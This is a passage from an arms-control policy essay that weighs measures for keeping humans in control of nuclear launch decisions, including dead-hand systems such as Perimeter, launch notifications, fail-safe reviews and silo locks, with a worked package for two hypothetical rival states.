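A sceptic could argue that governments will accept only measures that require them to give up nothing. They readily promise human control because they already have it or because nobody can check. They are far less willing to lock missiles or leave an enemy's satellites alone. If so, governments will adopt the measures from which a rival can learn least.

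This is a good reason to doubt declarations, but a weaker objection to launch notices and fail-safe reviews, which can prevent mistakes even if each government assumes the other is lying.

False comfort is a more serious problem. Saltini and Pan warn that without a measurable limit on risk, promises to keep humans in the loop provide "little more than an illusion of safety". The danger is greatest if a government believes the promise, changes its war plans, and strikes a command bunker it would otherwise have left alone. A state can safely let a rival's promise improve relations, but it cannot safely rely on that promise to justify a strike that would be disastrous if the promise were false.

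Some states may not want to reassure anyone. A government that issued a precise denial would lose any deterrence it gains from being vague about a dead hand. Russia might refuse to make a clear declaration about Perimeter for this reason, even if officers still make the decision to launch. Perry World House adds that states want to keep their options open while a technology is new. A proposal would have to offer such states something in return, such as a reduced threat to their own command networks.

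### A package for two rivals

Imagine two rivals, A and B. A has missiles in silos and on submarines. B has 180 missiles in silos and 120 on trucks, along with an old system like Perimeter that lets officers in a bunker decide whether to retaliate. Each suspects that the other has automated more than it admits, and neither will let inspectors into its command posts. They might agree on these steps:

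| Step | What it would rule out if both complied | What it would leave open | What each side would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify each other of all missile and space launches, and compare warning data at a centre in a neutral country | Most false alarms caused by tests and research rockets | Deception about a real attack | Some of what its sensors can see |
| Hold a fail-safe review every five years and publish a summary | Dangerous faults that the reviewers find and the government fixes | Anything the government hides from the reviewers | The kinds of problem, but not their locations |
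| Declare that a person must authorise each launch at the time | The excuse that switching on a machine counts as a decision | A secret breach, or an officer who obeys a checklist without judging | That B's system exists and has a human step |
| Agree not to attack or hack nuclear warning and command links | Setting off a hidden system by cutting those links | Accidental damage, and links that neither side has listed | Which links it considers nuclear |
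| Lock the missiles in silos and allow visits to randomly chosen ones | An immediate launch of those missiles by a person or a machine | Missiles on trucks and submarines | The layout and routine of some silos |

The order matters because the two sides start with little trust. Launch notices and reviews come first, since they would reduce accidents even if the declarations were lies. The neutral site would avoid the dispute over Russian taxes, but the two sides would still have to settle liability before anyone installed equipment. The locks come last because both sides would want evidence that their command networks were safer before they gave up a quick launch. A could go first, since its submarines would let it retaliate even if it lost every silo.

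If B had lied about its system, a hidden machine could still launch the 120 missiles on trucks, more than enough to destroy A's cities. A would therefore still have to plan as though striking B's bunkers and telephone lines might set the machine off.
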